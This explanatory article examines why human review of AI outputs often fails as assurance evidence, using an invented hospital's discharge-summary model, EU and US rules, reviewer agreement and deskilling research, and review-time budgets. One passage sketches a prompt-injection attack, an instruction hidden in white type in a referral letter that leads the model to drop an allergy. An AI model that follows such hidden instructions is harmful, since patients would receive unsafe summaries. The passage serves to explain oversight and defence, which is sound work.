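# The limits of human review in AI assurance

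## What human reviewers of AI systems are asked to do

In human review of artificial intelligence (AI), a person examines an AI system, or the text, scores and decisions it produces, and can correct or reject what is wrong. Doctors read machine-drafted notes, radiologists check machine readings of scans, and bank staff examine a credit model before the bank uses it to make lending decisions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) observes that people in many fields now treat such oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard. An organisation that calls its system safe because a qualified person reviews it is assuming that the reviewer would notice and stop the errors that matter, but it may never have checked this.

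### Assurance and the assurance case

Assurance means using evidence to justify confidence that a system meets its stated requirements. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) call a system assured when there are good reasons to believe that it will not behave in certain harmful ways, or will do so very rarely. They want "rarely" quantified, for example as no more than once in a million demands. They welcome work that makes an AI system more reliable but do not consider it assurance, because it sets no upper limit on the failures that remain.

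Engineers set out the reasons in an assurance case, a written argument that links claims about a system to the evidence for them. The argument is structured as a tree, with the main claim at the top, the smaller claims that together establish it below, and test results, measurements and records at the bottom. For example, a hospital that uses AI to draft discharge documents might claim that fewer than one document in a thousand reaches a patient with a serious error. That claim could rest on three smaller ones: the software makes such errors in at most 4% of drafts, a doctor reads every draft, and the doctor finds nearly all the errors. Tests can support the first claim, and a log of signatures is some evidence that a doctor opened every draft. The third claim needs separate evidence, because signatures do not show that the doctor found the errors.

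Bloomfield and Rushby argue that testing alone would take too long to establish the reliability that critical systems need. If a system has run for a certain number of hours without a failure, and engineers know nothing else about it, the best prediction is an even chance that it will run for as long again without one. Commercial aircraft need a rate of catastrophic failure no worse than about one in a billion hours, which would take about 115,000 years to establish by testing alone. Aircraft makers therefore also rely on understanding their designs in near-complete detail. Nobody can yet understand machine learning systems this well, because their behaviour emerges from training on examples and their inner workings are hard to inspect. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore assume that the AI component will sometimes be wrong, and they focus on guards around it that catch errors before they cause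 harm. A human reviewer is one such guard. Bloomfield and Rushby are wary of relying on human review, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, and partly because people and machines represent the same situation differently.

Testing can support more modest claims, such as one failure in a thousand, but the test cases must be a random sample of real use, and each result must be correctly judged a pass or a failure. For a medical document, a doctor usually makes that judgement. An assurance case can therefore depend on human judgement in both testing and daily use, and a weakness in that judgement may damage both.

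### System review and output review

In system review, reviewers examine a model and its evidence before release or after a change. In output review, they examine single outputs while the system is in use. Output review is called human-in-the-loop review when a person must examine an output before it takes effect. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish real-time oversight, in which a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report for one patient, from systemic oversight, in which a designer watches performance across many cases and eventually retrains the system. They add a third layer, in which compliance officers enforce regulations and contracts.

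System review and output review find different problems. A system reviewer works with aggregate data over days or weeks and can send the whole model back, but will not see the wrong dose in a summary that goes out tomorrow. An output reviewer can stop that summary, but is badly placed to notice that the model leaves out kidney function for one patient in fifty, because each omission looks like a single slip. A favourable system review also goes out of date when the vendor updates the model, because the evidence describes a system that the hospital no longer runs.

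Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe, which is a much harder test to pass than whether a review took place.

### An invented hospital

The hospital in this example and all its figures are invented. It uses a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to write its own) to draft discharge summaries, which record what happened during a patient's stay and which drugs the patient should now take. The model drafts 300 summaries a day, of which 12 (4%) contain a clinically significant error, such as a wrong dose or a missing allergy. Carefully checking a summary against the patient's record takes 12 minutes, and one doctor has 300 minutes a day for the work.

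This kind of error does occur. Bloomfield and Rushby cite Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text system, which can add phrases to its transcriptions and, in medical record keeping, produce incorrect lists of prescribed drugs.

Three measures describe what the doctor achieves. The catch rate is the share of real errors that a reviewer detects. The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that a reviewer wrongly rejects. The residual error rate is the share of outputs that are wrong and still pass review:

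residual error rate = error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose the doctor stops 9 of the 12 faulty summaries and also rejects 14 of the 288 sound ones. The catch rate is 75% and the false alarm rate is about 5%. The residual error rate is 4% × 0.25, or 1%, so three faulty summaries get past the doctor each day. The table compares this doctor with two extreme cases.

| Reviewer | Faulty summaries stopped (of 12) | Catch rate | Sound summaries rejected (of 288) | False alarm rate | Residual error rate |
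|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 4% |
| The doctor supposed above | 9 | 75% | 14 | about 5% | 1% |
| Rejects everything | 12 | 100% | 288 | 100% | 0% |

A high catch rate alone proves little, since a reviewer can reach 100% by rejecting every draft. False alarms also create extra work. The doctor in the middle row sends back 23 summaries, 14 of which have nothing wrong with them.

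To meet the claim of fewer than one error in a thousand, the doctor would have to catch more than 97.5% of the errors. Bloomfield and Rushby associate one in a thousand with weak assurance and one in a million with modest assurance. If one in a million is read as a rate per summary, the doctor would have to catch 99.9975% of the errors.

The hospital cannot tell from its own records which row it is in, because the log does not include missed errors. A reviewer who confirms nine errors in a day could have caught all of them when 3% of drafts were faulty, or could equally have caught a quarter of them when 12% were faulty.

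### How approval can fail as evidence

Anyone who concludes that a summary meets its requirements because a doctor approved it is assuming that the doctor looked properly and knew enough to recognise an error, and that a person could detect any error it contained. The doctor's signature looks the same even when one of these assumptions is false.

When time or money is short, we can't assume that the doctor looked at every summary. Checking 300 summaries carefully would take 3,600 minutes, or 60 hours, each day, which is twelve times what the hospital has. In 300 minutes the doctor can check 25 summaries carefully. If the hospital picks those 25 at random, they will contain on average one of the day's 12 errors. Even if the doctor catches every error in those 25, the overall catch rate will be about 8%, and on average 11 faulty summaries will still go out. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The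 Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that an organisation can keep human oversight in name when its reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to exercise it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, discuss AI companies whose staff approve machine-written code. They argue that volume threatens to overwhelm reviewers long before the outputs become too hard for experts, and that approval without comprehension is meaningless. At the hospital, a quick look may still catch a glaring mistake, so the second claim is too strong there, but a quick look supports only the claim that the summary has no glaring mistakes.

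A doctor whose expertise is too narrow can miss errors even with unlimited time. A general physician can read every line of a transplant patient's summary and still approve a dangerous dose of a drug that only transplant specialists prescribe. The approval is then good evidence about the parts the physician understands, but almost no evidence about the rest.

Bloomfield and Rushby recount an aviation accident that shows how a small gap in knowledge can mislead qualified people. In January 1989 a fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737-400, and smoke filled the cabin. The pilots knew earlier models of the 737, on which the ventilation equipment was on the right engine, so they took the smoke as a sign that the right engine had failed. On the 737-400 the equipment was on the left engine. Although several instruments correctly indicated a fault in the left engine,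 the pilots shut down the healthy right one. The damaged engine then failed under the extra load, and 47 people died near Kegworth.

Even a well-chosen specialist with plenty of time cannot judge some outputs. Suppose the hospital's model also writes that a patient has a 17% chance of returning within a month. The doctor can say whether the figure seems plausible, but cannot tell from the patient's record whether it should have been 17% or 25%. Seeing whether the patient returns will not settle it either. The doctor's approval means only that the output did not look odd, and wrong outputs may not look odd if the model writes fluently.

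The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Hiring eleven more doctors would solve the hospital's shortage of time but would not help with the 17%. A transplant specialist who has one minute per summary is hardly better off than the general physician. The doctor also needs the authority to correct errors, because an error that the doctor finds but isn't allowed to correct still reaches the patient. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

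### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, places detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, a category that includes certain uses in employment, education, credit and law enforcement. It separates the provider, who develops the system or puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it. The provider's duty to make oversight possible stands in Article 14. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

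- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop.

Article 26, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Deployers must also monitor the system's operation and keep the logs they control, generally for at least six months.

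Neither article sets a minimum time per output, names a qualification or fixes a catch rate. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when carrying out the provider's oversight measures, so the provider must design for awareness of automation bias while the deployer decides how many summaries one doctor reviews. Bodkin and colleagues note that Article 14 does not specify well how much overseers must understand. Article 14 gives a precise number only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

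None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law. Legislators cited the late arrival of technical standards and national supervisory structures. The regulation also softened the Act's general duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI, and now have to take measures to support that understanding.

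The National Law Review lists medical devices among the products in the second group, so the invented hospital's drafting tool would probably face the 2028 date if it counts as a medical device and needs an outside conformity assessment. The tool might also fall outside the high-risk rules altogether. The regulation's recitals exclude systems that serve solely for user assistance or service efficiency from "safety functions". A vendor could well describe a drafting tool in those terms, though the classification would not change the 12 errors a day.

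### What US bank regulators expect

Banks have a longer tradition of reviewing models. In April 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from decisions based on wrong or misused models. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). The new guidance includes "effective challenge" in sound practice, which means critical analysis by objective experts who can bring about changes throughout a model's life. These experts need appropriate expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to get changes made.

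The notable addition is independence, which Article 26 of the AI Act does not mention. A hospital could therefore satisfy the article's wording with a reviewer who had campaigned to buy the software.

Effective challenge belongs mainly to system review. Banks generally validate a model before its first use. Validators examine its design and assumptions, compare its outputs with what later happened, and keep monitoring it as markets and customers change. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before validating it, the agencies suggest limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. A bank that buys a model may never see the vendor's code or data, but the agencies still expect the bank to understand the model's design and check its performance. When a model's design relies heavily on expert judgement, they recommend evaluating that judgement through quantitative comparison with outcomes. The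 hospital could do the same by comparing what its doctor approved with the errors that later came to light.

The guidance has little legal force. The agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they may act against unsafe practices or breaches of law that result from poor management of model risk. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks with some independence. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving" and tell banks to use their own risk management and governance to choose suitable controls. KPMG, the consultancy, reports that the agencies expect to issue a request for information on AI models, including generative and agentic AI.

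Bodkin and colleagues take the exclusion as a sign that even the most mature discipline of model risk management does not cover these systems. Its principles could still apply, since a language model that drafts loan assessments needs competent and independent critics as much as a credit score does. But banks lack guidance on how to challenge a system whose output is free text, and on which experts should do it. The AI Act's phrase "necessary competence" also leaves the choice of experts open.

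## Working out which expertise a review needs

An organisation therefore has to work out for itself which experts it needs. It is safer to begin with the requirements than with whoever is available, because otherwise the review will cover whatever that person happens to know. The organisation lists what the system must and must not do, and writes down what evidence would show whether each requirement is met. It then names the competence needed to judge that evidence and compares this with the people it has. There is a gap wherever nobody on the team can judge the evidence, the evidence does not exist, or the vendor will not hand it over.

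It also helps to write down who is responsible for each judgement. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which deals with AI in public services, recommends recording who justifies an assessment, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action.

### The hospital's requirements

The table applies this procedure to the invented hospital, whose only reviewer so far is a general physician.

| Requirement | Evidence that would settle it | Competence needed to judge the evidence | Can the doctor judge it? | Gap |
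|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical content is correct and complete | Random sample of summaries, checked against full patient records | Physician in the patient's specialty | Yes, in general medicine | Transplant and other specialist patients |
| Drug doses are right | Doses compared with the prescription chart, kidney function and the patient's other drugs | Clinical pharmacist | Partly: common drugs | Specialist drugs, rare interactions |
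| Patient data stays private | Map of where the data goes, vendor contract, access logs | Data protection officer | No | What the vendor stores and reuses |
| Instructions hidden in records have no effect | Tests with planted instructions | Security tester who knows language models | No | No such tester on the staff |
| Errors are no more common in some patient groups | Error rates by age, sex, first language and illness | Statistician, using errors that clinicians have marked | No | Too few marked summaries for small groups |
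| The tool fits ward routine | Observation of discharges on busy wards | Nurses, ward pharmacists, junior doctors | Partly: the doctor's own work | Night and weekend discharges |
| An update makes nothing worse | Old and new versions run on the same test records | Test engineer and statistician, with clinicians to mark errors | No | Vendor may update without notice |

The doctor can properly judge only the clinical content, and only for patients in general medicine. The doctor can partly judge doses and ward routine, but cannot judge the other four requirements, and reading more summaries would not help much.

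A language model that summarises patient records takes in both the record and its own instructions as text, and may not keep them apart. Someone could hide an instruction in a referral letter, perhaps in white type on a white page, and it might lead the model to leave out an allergy. A doctor who compared the summary with the record could notice the missing allergy, but would probably take it for an ordinary mistake. Finding out which hidden instructions work requires someone who knows how to attack such systems and has time to try.

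Checking whether the model performs equally well across patient groups requires statistics. Suppose that 5% of the hospital's patients need an interpreter, and that the model makes errors in 8% of their summaries and in 4% of everyone else's. A doctor who carefully checks 25 summaries a day would find an error in this group about once every ten days, compared with once every twenty if the group had the ordinary error rate. Nobody would notice that difference from memory. A statistician who wanted an 80% chance of detecting it, and accepted a 5% risk of reporting a difference that does not exist, would need about 550 marked summaries from each group. At 12 minutes per summary, marking them would take 110 hours for each group.

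Clinicians still have to mark the errors, because a statistician cannot tell a wrong dose from a right one. The hospital doesn't need everyone in the table every day. Output review needs physicians and a pharmacist. The data protection officer, security tester, statistician and test engineer are needed mainly for system review, so the hospital could borrow or hire them for a few days before release and again after each major update.

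A second language model added to fill a gap in a review's expertise may have the same gap. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compared three AI tools with human reviewers of the instruction files that steer software agents. The tools raised only 5–7% of the human reviewers' concerns about checkable facts, and at most 2.2% of their concerns about whether an instruction should exist.

### How much reviewers know about the system

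Even qualified reviewers may know too little about the particular system they are reviewing. Safety engineers, who have used assurance cases for over fifty years, know this problem well. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) explain in *LLMs as Judges* that someone writing an assurance case may assume that reviewers know the system as well as its developers do, when most reviewers know much less and can become confused. Reviewers must also find the argument in the documents before they can criticise it. The safety case for one air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. With so much material, reviewers may concentrate on how the case is presented and barely examine its argument.

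Yu and colleagues take these points mainly from a 2007 paper by Kelly and from the standard for Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing assurance cases as diagrams. The points are good evidence that the problem exists but give little idea of its size. In their own experiments, Yu and colleagues tested language models as reviewers of assurance cases. The models found some real faults but also made things up and wrote comments too general to be useful, and Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers are still necessary.

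Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University also found gaps in knowledge among the people closest to a system. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a process for outsiders to assess an AI system, from the first decision to use AI through to monitoring in service. The assessors interview the organisation's leaders, the system's designers and developers, the staff who deploy it, its end users and the communities it affects. A chart shows how much responsibility each role has at each stage, so the assessors know whom to ask about what. They then rate how the team worked and the results it got, on a scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". They can also report that they had too little access to reach a verdict, and the hospital's reviewers should have that option as well.

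Kim and colleagues tried the process on two systems. One tagged business documents at a large private firm, where they interviewed four employees. The other helped a public agency allocate housing, and they interviewed seven people there. An end user of the housing tool found the questions so far from their usual way of thinking that they said "I don't know if I was helpful". The user also doubted that people in need of housing would understand the questions at all. Staff turnover had left further gaps. Three successive teams had worked on the housing tool, and a leader interviewed about the document tool had not been there when the firm decided what the tool was for.

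The interviews uncovered problems that an accuracy test would have missed. The firm had not adequately consulted the intended users of its document tool at the outset, and one designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". The firm never deployed the tool. At the hospital, a nurse on the review team might raise this kind of objection before anyone paid for the software.

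This was an early trial of the researchers' own method on two systems. They collected no data on how well either system performed, so the trial cannot show whether the assessments were correct. The gaps in knowledge are still credible, because the people interviewed described their own. The hospital can allow for such gaps by starting early, using ward staff's own words in its questions, and letting every reviewer answer "I cannot judge this".

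### Whether the expertise exists at all

So far the difficulty has been finding the right people and informing them. Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that for general-purpose AI, the right people may not exist. By general-purpose AI they mean systems built on large language models, which people can direct to almost any task by writing an instruction. The two University of Leeds researchers use policing as their main case. Their July 2026 paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

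Relins and Birks argue that an expert needs criteria, methods and evidence from earlier work to assess a system. For a narrow system, such as one that matches faces, all of these exist. Its developers decided in advance what counts as a right answer, they can calculate an error rate, and what one user learns about the tool is useful to the next. A language model writes open-ended prose, for which there is often no agreed standard of success. A summary can mislead by leaving something out, even if every sentence in it is true. Findings from one use carry over poorly to another, and an update may change the model's behaviour. Relins and Birks conclude that a call for expert evaluation invokes "expertise that does not yet exist". In a separate argument, they doubt that a reviewer can verify a model's prose without redoing the work.

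The best reply is that the hospital only has to evaluate discharge summaries, not everything a language model can do, and a pharmacist already knows how to decide whether a dose is right. Relins and Birks anticipate part of this reply by counting any system built on a general-purpose model as general-purpose "however narrow its packaged task appears", because it inherits the model's weaknesses. It does inherit them, and the pharmacist cannot foresee which drug the model will get wrong next. But the hospital can count errors without foreseeing them. If the pharmacist correctly marks a large enough random sample of real summaries, the hospital can estimate the error rate for doses, at least until the next update.

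By Relins and Birks's own account, money and time could remedy the shortage of expertise. They describe the missing research as "feasible", and they cite national AI safety institutes as proof that governments can gather this kind of expertise in one place. They want police forces to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until suitable methods and findings exist, and an independent regulator to pool the few people who can produce them.

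Their claim seems too broad for doses and for most clinical content. It is much more convincing where competent people share no standard, which might be the case if the hospital's model wrote a paragraph on how well a patient would cope at home. It is also convincing for hidden instructions, since a tester can show that particular attacks fail but has no accepted way to show that all attacks will fail. For requirements like these, the hospital should write "nobody yet" in the competence column and either drop that use of the model or make no claim about it.

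### Combining reviewers

If competent reviewers exist, the hospital may want two of them to read the same summary. The second reviewer adds less when both tend to overlook the same errors (correlated misses).

To see how much, score each real error 1 if a reviewer misses it and 0 if the reviewer catches it. The average score is that reviewer's miss rate, *q*, and its variance is *q*(1 − *q*). If the two reviewers' misses had nothing to do with each other, both would miss a share *q*₁*q*₂ of the errors. The covariance of their scores is the amount by which the real share exceeds this. The correlation, *ρ*, is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances. Rearranging gives:

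share both miss = *q*₁*q*₂ + *ρ* × √[*q*₁(1 − *q*₁) × *q*₂(1 − *q*₂)]

combined catch rate = 1 − share both miss

If each reviewer catches 60% of the errors, *q* is 0.4 for both, and the share both miss is 0.16 + 0.24*ρ*. The last column of the table applies this to the invented hospital's 12 faulty summaries a day.

| Correlation of misses | Share both miss | Combined catch rate | Faulty summaries that still go out |
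|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 16% | 84% | 1.9 |
| 0.4 | 25.6% | about 74% | 3.1 |
| 1 (the same errors) | 40% | 60% | 4.8 |

A single reviewer would also let 4.8 through, so in the bottom row the hospital pays for a second reviewer without getting a better result. Multiplying the two miss rates in an assurance case is valid only if the top row applies, so the case needs evidence that it does. The formula also holds when one reviewer is a language model.

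Two reviewers with different expertise can catch more errors together than two equally accurate reviewers whose misses are independent. Suppose half of the hospital's errors concern doses and half concern other clinical content. A pharmacist catches 90% of the dose errors and 10% of the others, while a physician does the reverse, so each catches 50% overall. If their misses are independent within each kind of error, they both miss 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of errors, so together they catch 91%. Two independent reviewers who each caught 50% of every kind of error would together catch only 75%. The correlation between the pharmacist's and the physician's misses is −0.64, because each tends to catch what the other misses. Two general physicians with the same training are more likely to have positively correlated misses, since neither may know the transplant drug.

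All these figures assume that either reviewer can stop a summary. If the hospital sent a draft back only when both objected, two reviewers who each catch 60% of faulty summaries, with a correlation of 0.4, would stop just 46% of them, fewer than either would alone. Letting either reviewer stop a summary causes more false alarms. Two reviewers who each wrongly reject 5% of sound summaries will together reject nearly 10% if their mistakes are independent, or about 28 a day instead of 14. The second reviewer should also decide before seeing the first one's verdict, because knowing that someone has already signed off could make them check less carefully.

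### How far expert reviewers agree

Two reviewers can also differ because they have different ideas of what an error is. One of the best measurements of disagreement between experts comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In 2014 and again in 2021, its organisers gave about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, look back at it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report the 2021 repeat and compare the two in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

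| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The committees did better than chance, but a paper that one committee accepted had only an even chance of being accepted by the other. Some of these disagreements were close calls, and the 2021 disagreement rate fell to 16% when Beygelzimer and colleagues counted decisions that a committee had marked as borderline as agreeing with the neighbouring verdict. The committees agreed least about which papers were best. One picked 29 papers for special presentation and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

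Cortes and Lawrence traced the inconsistency to the scores individual reviewers gave. They split each score into the quality that all the paper's reviewers saw in it, the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. After removing the effect of harshness or generosity, they found that about half of the remaining variation came from shared quality and about half from personal opinion.

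Reviewers of research have to judge novelty and interest, which are more a matter of taste than whether a dose is wrong. But one part of the 2021 experiment was closer to catching errors. Reviewers could flag a paper for possible ethical problems, which were rare and which they had to notice for themselves. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute this partly to uncertainty about which papers reviewers ought to flag. Clinicians could be similarly unsure what the hospital means by "clinically significant error". Doctors might disagree, for example, about whether it covers a summary that omits a drug stopped on the first day of the stay.

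The hospital can find this out with little effort by having two doctors mark the same sample separately, compare their marks, and write a rule for each kind of case on which they differ. Agreement alone isn't enough, though. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that chose papers by the length of their reference lists would be consistent and wrong. Similarly, two doctors who sign every summary always agree but catch no errors.

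### How reviewers lose their expertise

A reviewer who is competent when the hospital introduces the tool may not remain competent. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this happens to operators of industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), with some examples from aircraft. Automation leaves the operator to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and people recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. Operators develop working knowledge of a process only by controlling it and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching cannot replace practice. Yet they have to step in when the process is behaving oddly, which takes more skill than usual.

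Bainbridge also reported a concern that the people monitoring automated plants were relying on skills they had gained by running the plants by hand, which later generations could not be expected to have. The hospital's doctor may have learned where discharge summaries go wrong by writing thousands of them, while a doctor who starts work next year may only ever correct drafts.

Bainbridge reasoned from studies of plant operators and research on attention and memory. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested a related idea in a randomized experiment, carried out through a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which itself makes AI assistants. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Half could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution,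 while the other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI on the ideas behind the library, reading code and finding faults in it.

The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, although Shen and Tamkin give it as 17%. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations, and one at least that large would arise by chance about once in a hundred such experiments if AI made no difference (*p* = 0.010). The group with AI was not significantly faster, partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes composing questions to the assistant. The gap in scores was widest on finding faults, the skill that a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. Shen and Tamkin suggest that practice explains this, since the typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one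 for the typical programmer with AI.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. Shen and Tamkin used screen recordings to sort the AI group into six patterns of use. Four participants who handed over all the coding averaged 39% on the quiz, and four who kept asking the assistant to find and fix faults averaged 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and because participants chose their own approach, the more able or curious programmers may simply have asked better questions.

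The main result is more reliable, but it covers one library, about an hour and a quiz taken straight afterwards. It shows that people learned less of a new skill when they had AI, but not that experts lose a skill they already have, which was Bainbridge's point about plant operators. In the hospital, it applies most directly to junior doctors, who are still learning what a good summary contains.

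Bainbridge proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. She added that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need anyone to step in, may require the most spending on training. Software teams have begun to try similar measures. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) reports that practitioners recommend rotating reviewers, walking through code together and holding regular sessions to check that people understand what AI wrote. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which would test a development team's collective understanding without AI help. The hospital could ask each reviewing doctor to write a few summaries a week from the patient's record alone, and ask junior doctors to write many more before they review any drafts. Those hours would have to come out of the time for checking, which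 is already short.

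## Budgeting reviewers' time

To see how short the time is, compare the work that arrives with the hours available. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, gives the condition that a genuine review has to meet:

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

Here *V* is the number of outputs that need review in a period, *L* is the reviewer time needed to check each one at the required depth, and *C* is the reviewer time available. At the invented hospital, *V* × *L* is twelve times *C*, so the doctor can check only 25 of the day's 300 drafts. If the hospital held back every draft until someone had checked it, the queue would grow by 275 a day. After ten days it would contain 2,750 drafts, or 110 days' work for one doctor.

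Hospitals cannot hold discharge summaries for months, so this queue would probably never form. The doctor would speed up to an average of one minute per draft and sign them all. So the lack of a backlog is not evidence that reviewers have enough time.

### Three ways to spend the time

Suppose a careful 12-minute check catches 80% of errors and a one-minute skim catches 20%. All the figures in this example are invented. The hospital could ask its doctor to skim every draft or to check only the 25 riskiest, or it could employ twelve doctors to check every draft carefully. The middle row assumes that the 25 riskiest drafts contain half of the day's 12 errors.

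| Choice | Reviewer minutes a day | Errors caught (of 12) | Faulty summaries that still go out | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skim all 300 drafts | 300 | 2.4 | 9.6 | 3.2% |
| Check the 25 riskiest | 300 | 4.8 | 7.2 | 2.4% |
| Employ twelve doctors | 3,600 | 9.6 | 2.4 | 0.8% |

Checking the riskiest drafts catches twice as many errors as skimming, at the same cost. Employing twelve doctors doubles the number again, but each of the eleven extra doctors catches less than half an additional error a day. Whether that is worth eleven salaries depends on how much a missed error harms patients. Even with twelve doctors, the hospital would be far from meeting its claim of fewer than one serious error per thousand summaries, or fewer than 0.3 a day.

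The time needed is higher still, because the 12 minutes cover checking but not correcting. Naito counts the work that follows a judgement as part of the time per output. If the twelve doctors also reject 5% of the 288 sound drafts, they will send back about 24 drafts a day in total. Dealing with those at 10 minutes each would take 240 minutes, or most of a thirteenth doctor's time.

The hospital could also use the tool for only 25 patients a day, which would let the doctor check every draft properly. Ward doctors would then have to write the other 275 summaries themselves, so the hospital would lose most of the time it hoped to save, and those summaries would contain errors too.

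### Why hiring may only postpone the problem

Hiring works if the volume stays put. Naito considers what happens when it doesn't. Suppose reviewers can handle *s* times the present load, and the load grows by a fraction *g* each year. If nobody hires any more reviewers, the load will exceed their capacity after

ln *s* / ln(1 + *g*) years.

If demand for review grows 30% a year, an organisation with twice the capacity it needs will run short in 2.6 years, and one with four times the capacity in only 5.3. At 15% growth, twice the needed capacity lasts 5.0 years. Adding the same number of reviewers each year delays the shortfall, but compound growth in demand eventually exceeds what they can review.

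Naito writes about institutions that cannot control what people send them, such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in the previous month, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Naito proposes estimating the burden of each submission from features anyone can count, such as claims and pages, and capping the total that enters review. The argument is theoretical, and Naito describes the capacity condition as an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions.

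Naito excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, because its volume depends on a caseload the institution controls. Discharge summaries are similar, since the hospital cannot discharge more patients than it admits. Twelve doctors would still be enough until the hospital also started using the tool for referral letters and clinic notes.

### What a risk signal must achieve

Selection did well in the table only because the 25 selected drafts contained half the errors. Twenty-five drafts chosen at random would contain one error on average, and the doctor would catch 0.8 errors a day. Skimming catches three times as many, so it is the better use of time when all drafts are equally risky. In 12 minutes, the doctor can either skim 12 drafts with a 20% chance of catching each error, or check one draft with an 80% chance.

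A risk signal, meaning any score or rule that ranks drafts by how likely they are to be wrong, has to overcome that disadvantage. Selection beats skimming when

share of errors in the selected drafts > skim catch rate / careful catch rate.

For the hospital, the right-hand side is 20% / 80%, or 25%. The 25 selected drafts must therefore contain more than three of the 12 errors, an error rate above 12%, compared with 4% overall. This threshold rises with the share of errors that skimming catches. If skimming caught 40%, the selected drafts would have to contain more than half of the errors, and the selection in the table would only break even.

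Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, provide a formula for the reliability of the whole arrangement. They work mainly at the AI company Scale AI, and their method looks for the cheapest review policy that meets a chosen target. In slightly simplified notation,

*R* = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *r*

where *c* is the share of outputs that the organisation accepts without review, *a* is the share of those that are right, and *r* is the share of reviewed outputs that are right after review. When the hospital's doctor checks the 25 riskiest drafts, *c* is 275/300 and *a* is 269/275, or 97.8%. Of the 25 reviewed drafts, 1.2 are still wrong on average, so *r* is 95.2%. The total comes to 97.6%, which matches the residual error rate of 2.4% in the table. The reviewed drafts end up slightly worse than the unreviewed ones because they started out so much worse. Chatrath and colleagues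 warn that *r* may change with the selection rule, since a stricter rule may send reviewers harder cases.

They applied the method to 16 AI systems and 750 questions about patient records. One question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and a confidence level. The policy accepted verdicts above a confidence threshold and sent the rest to a human reviewer.

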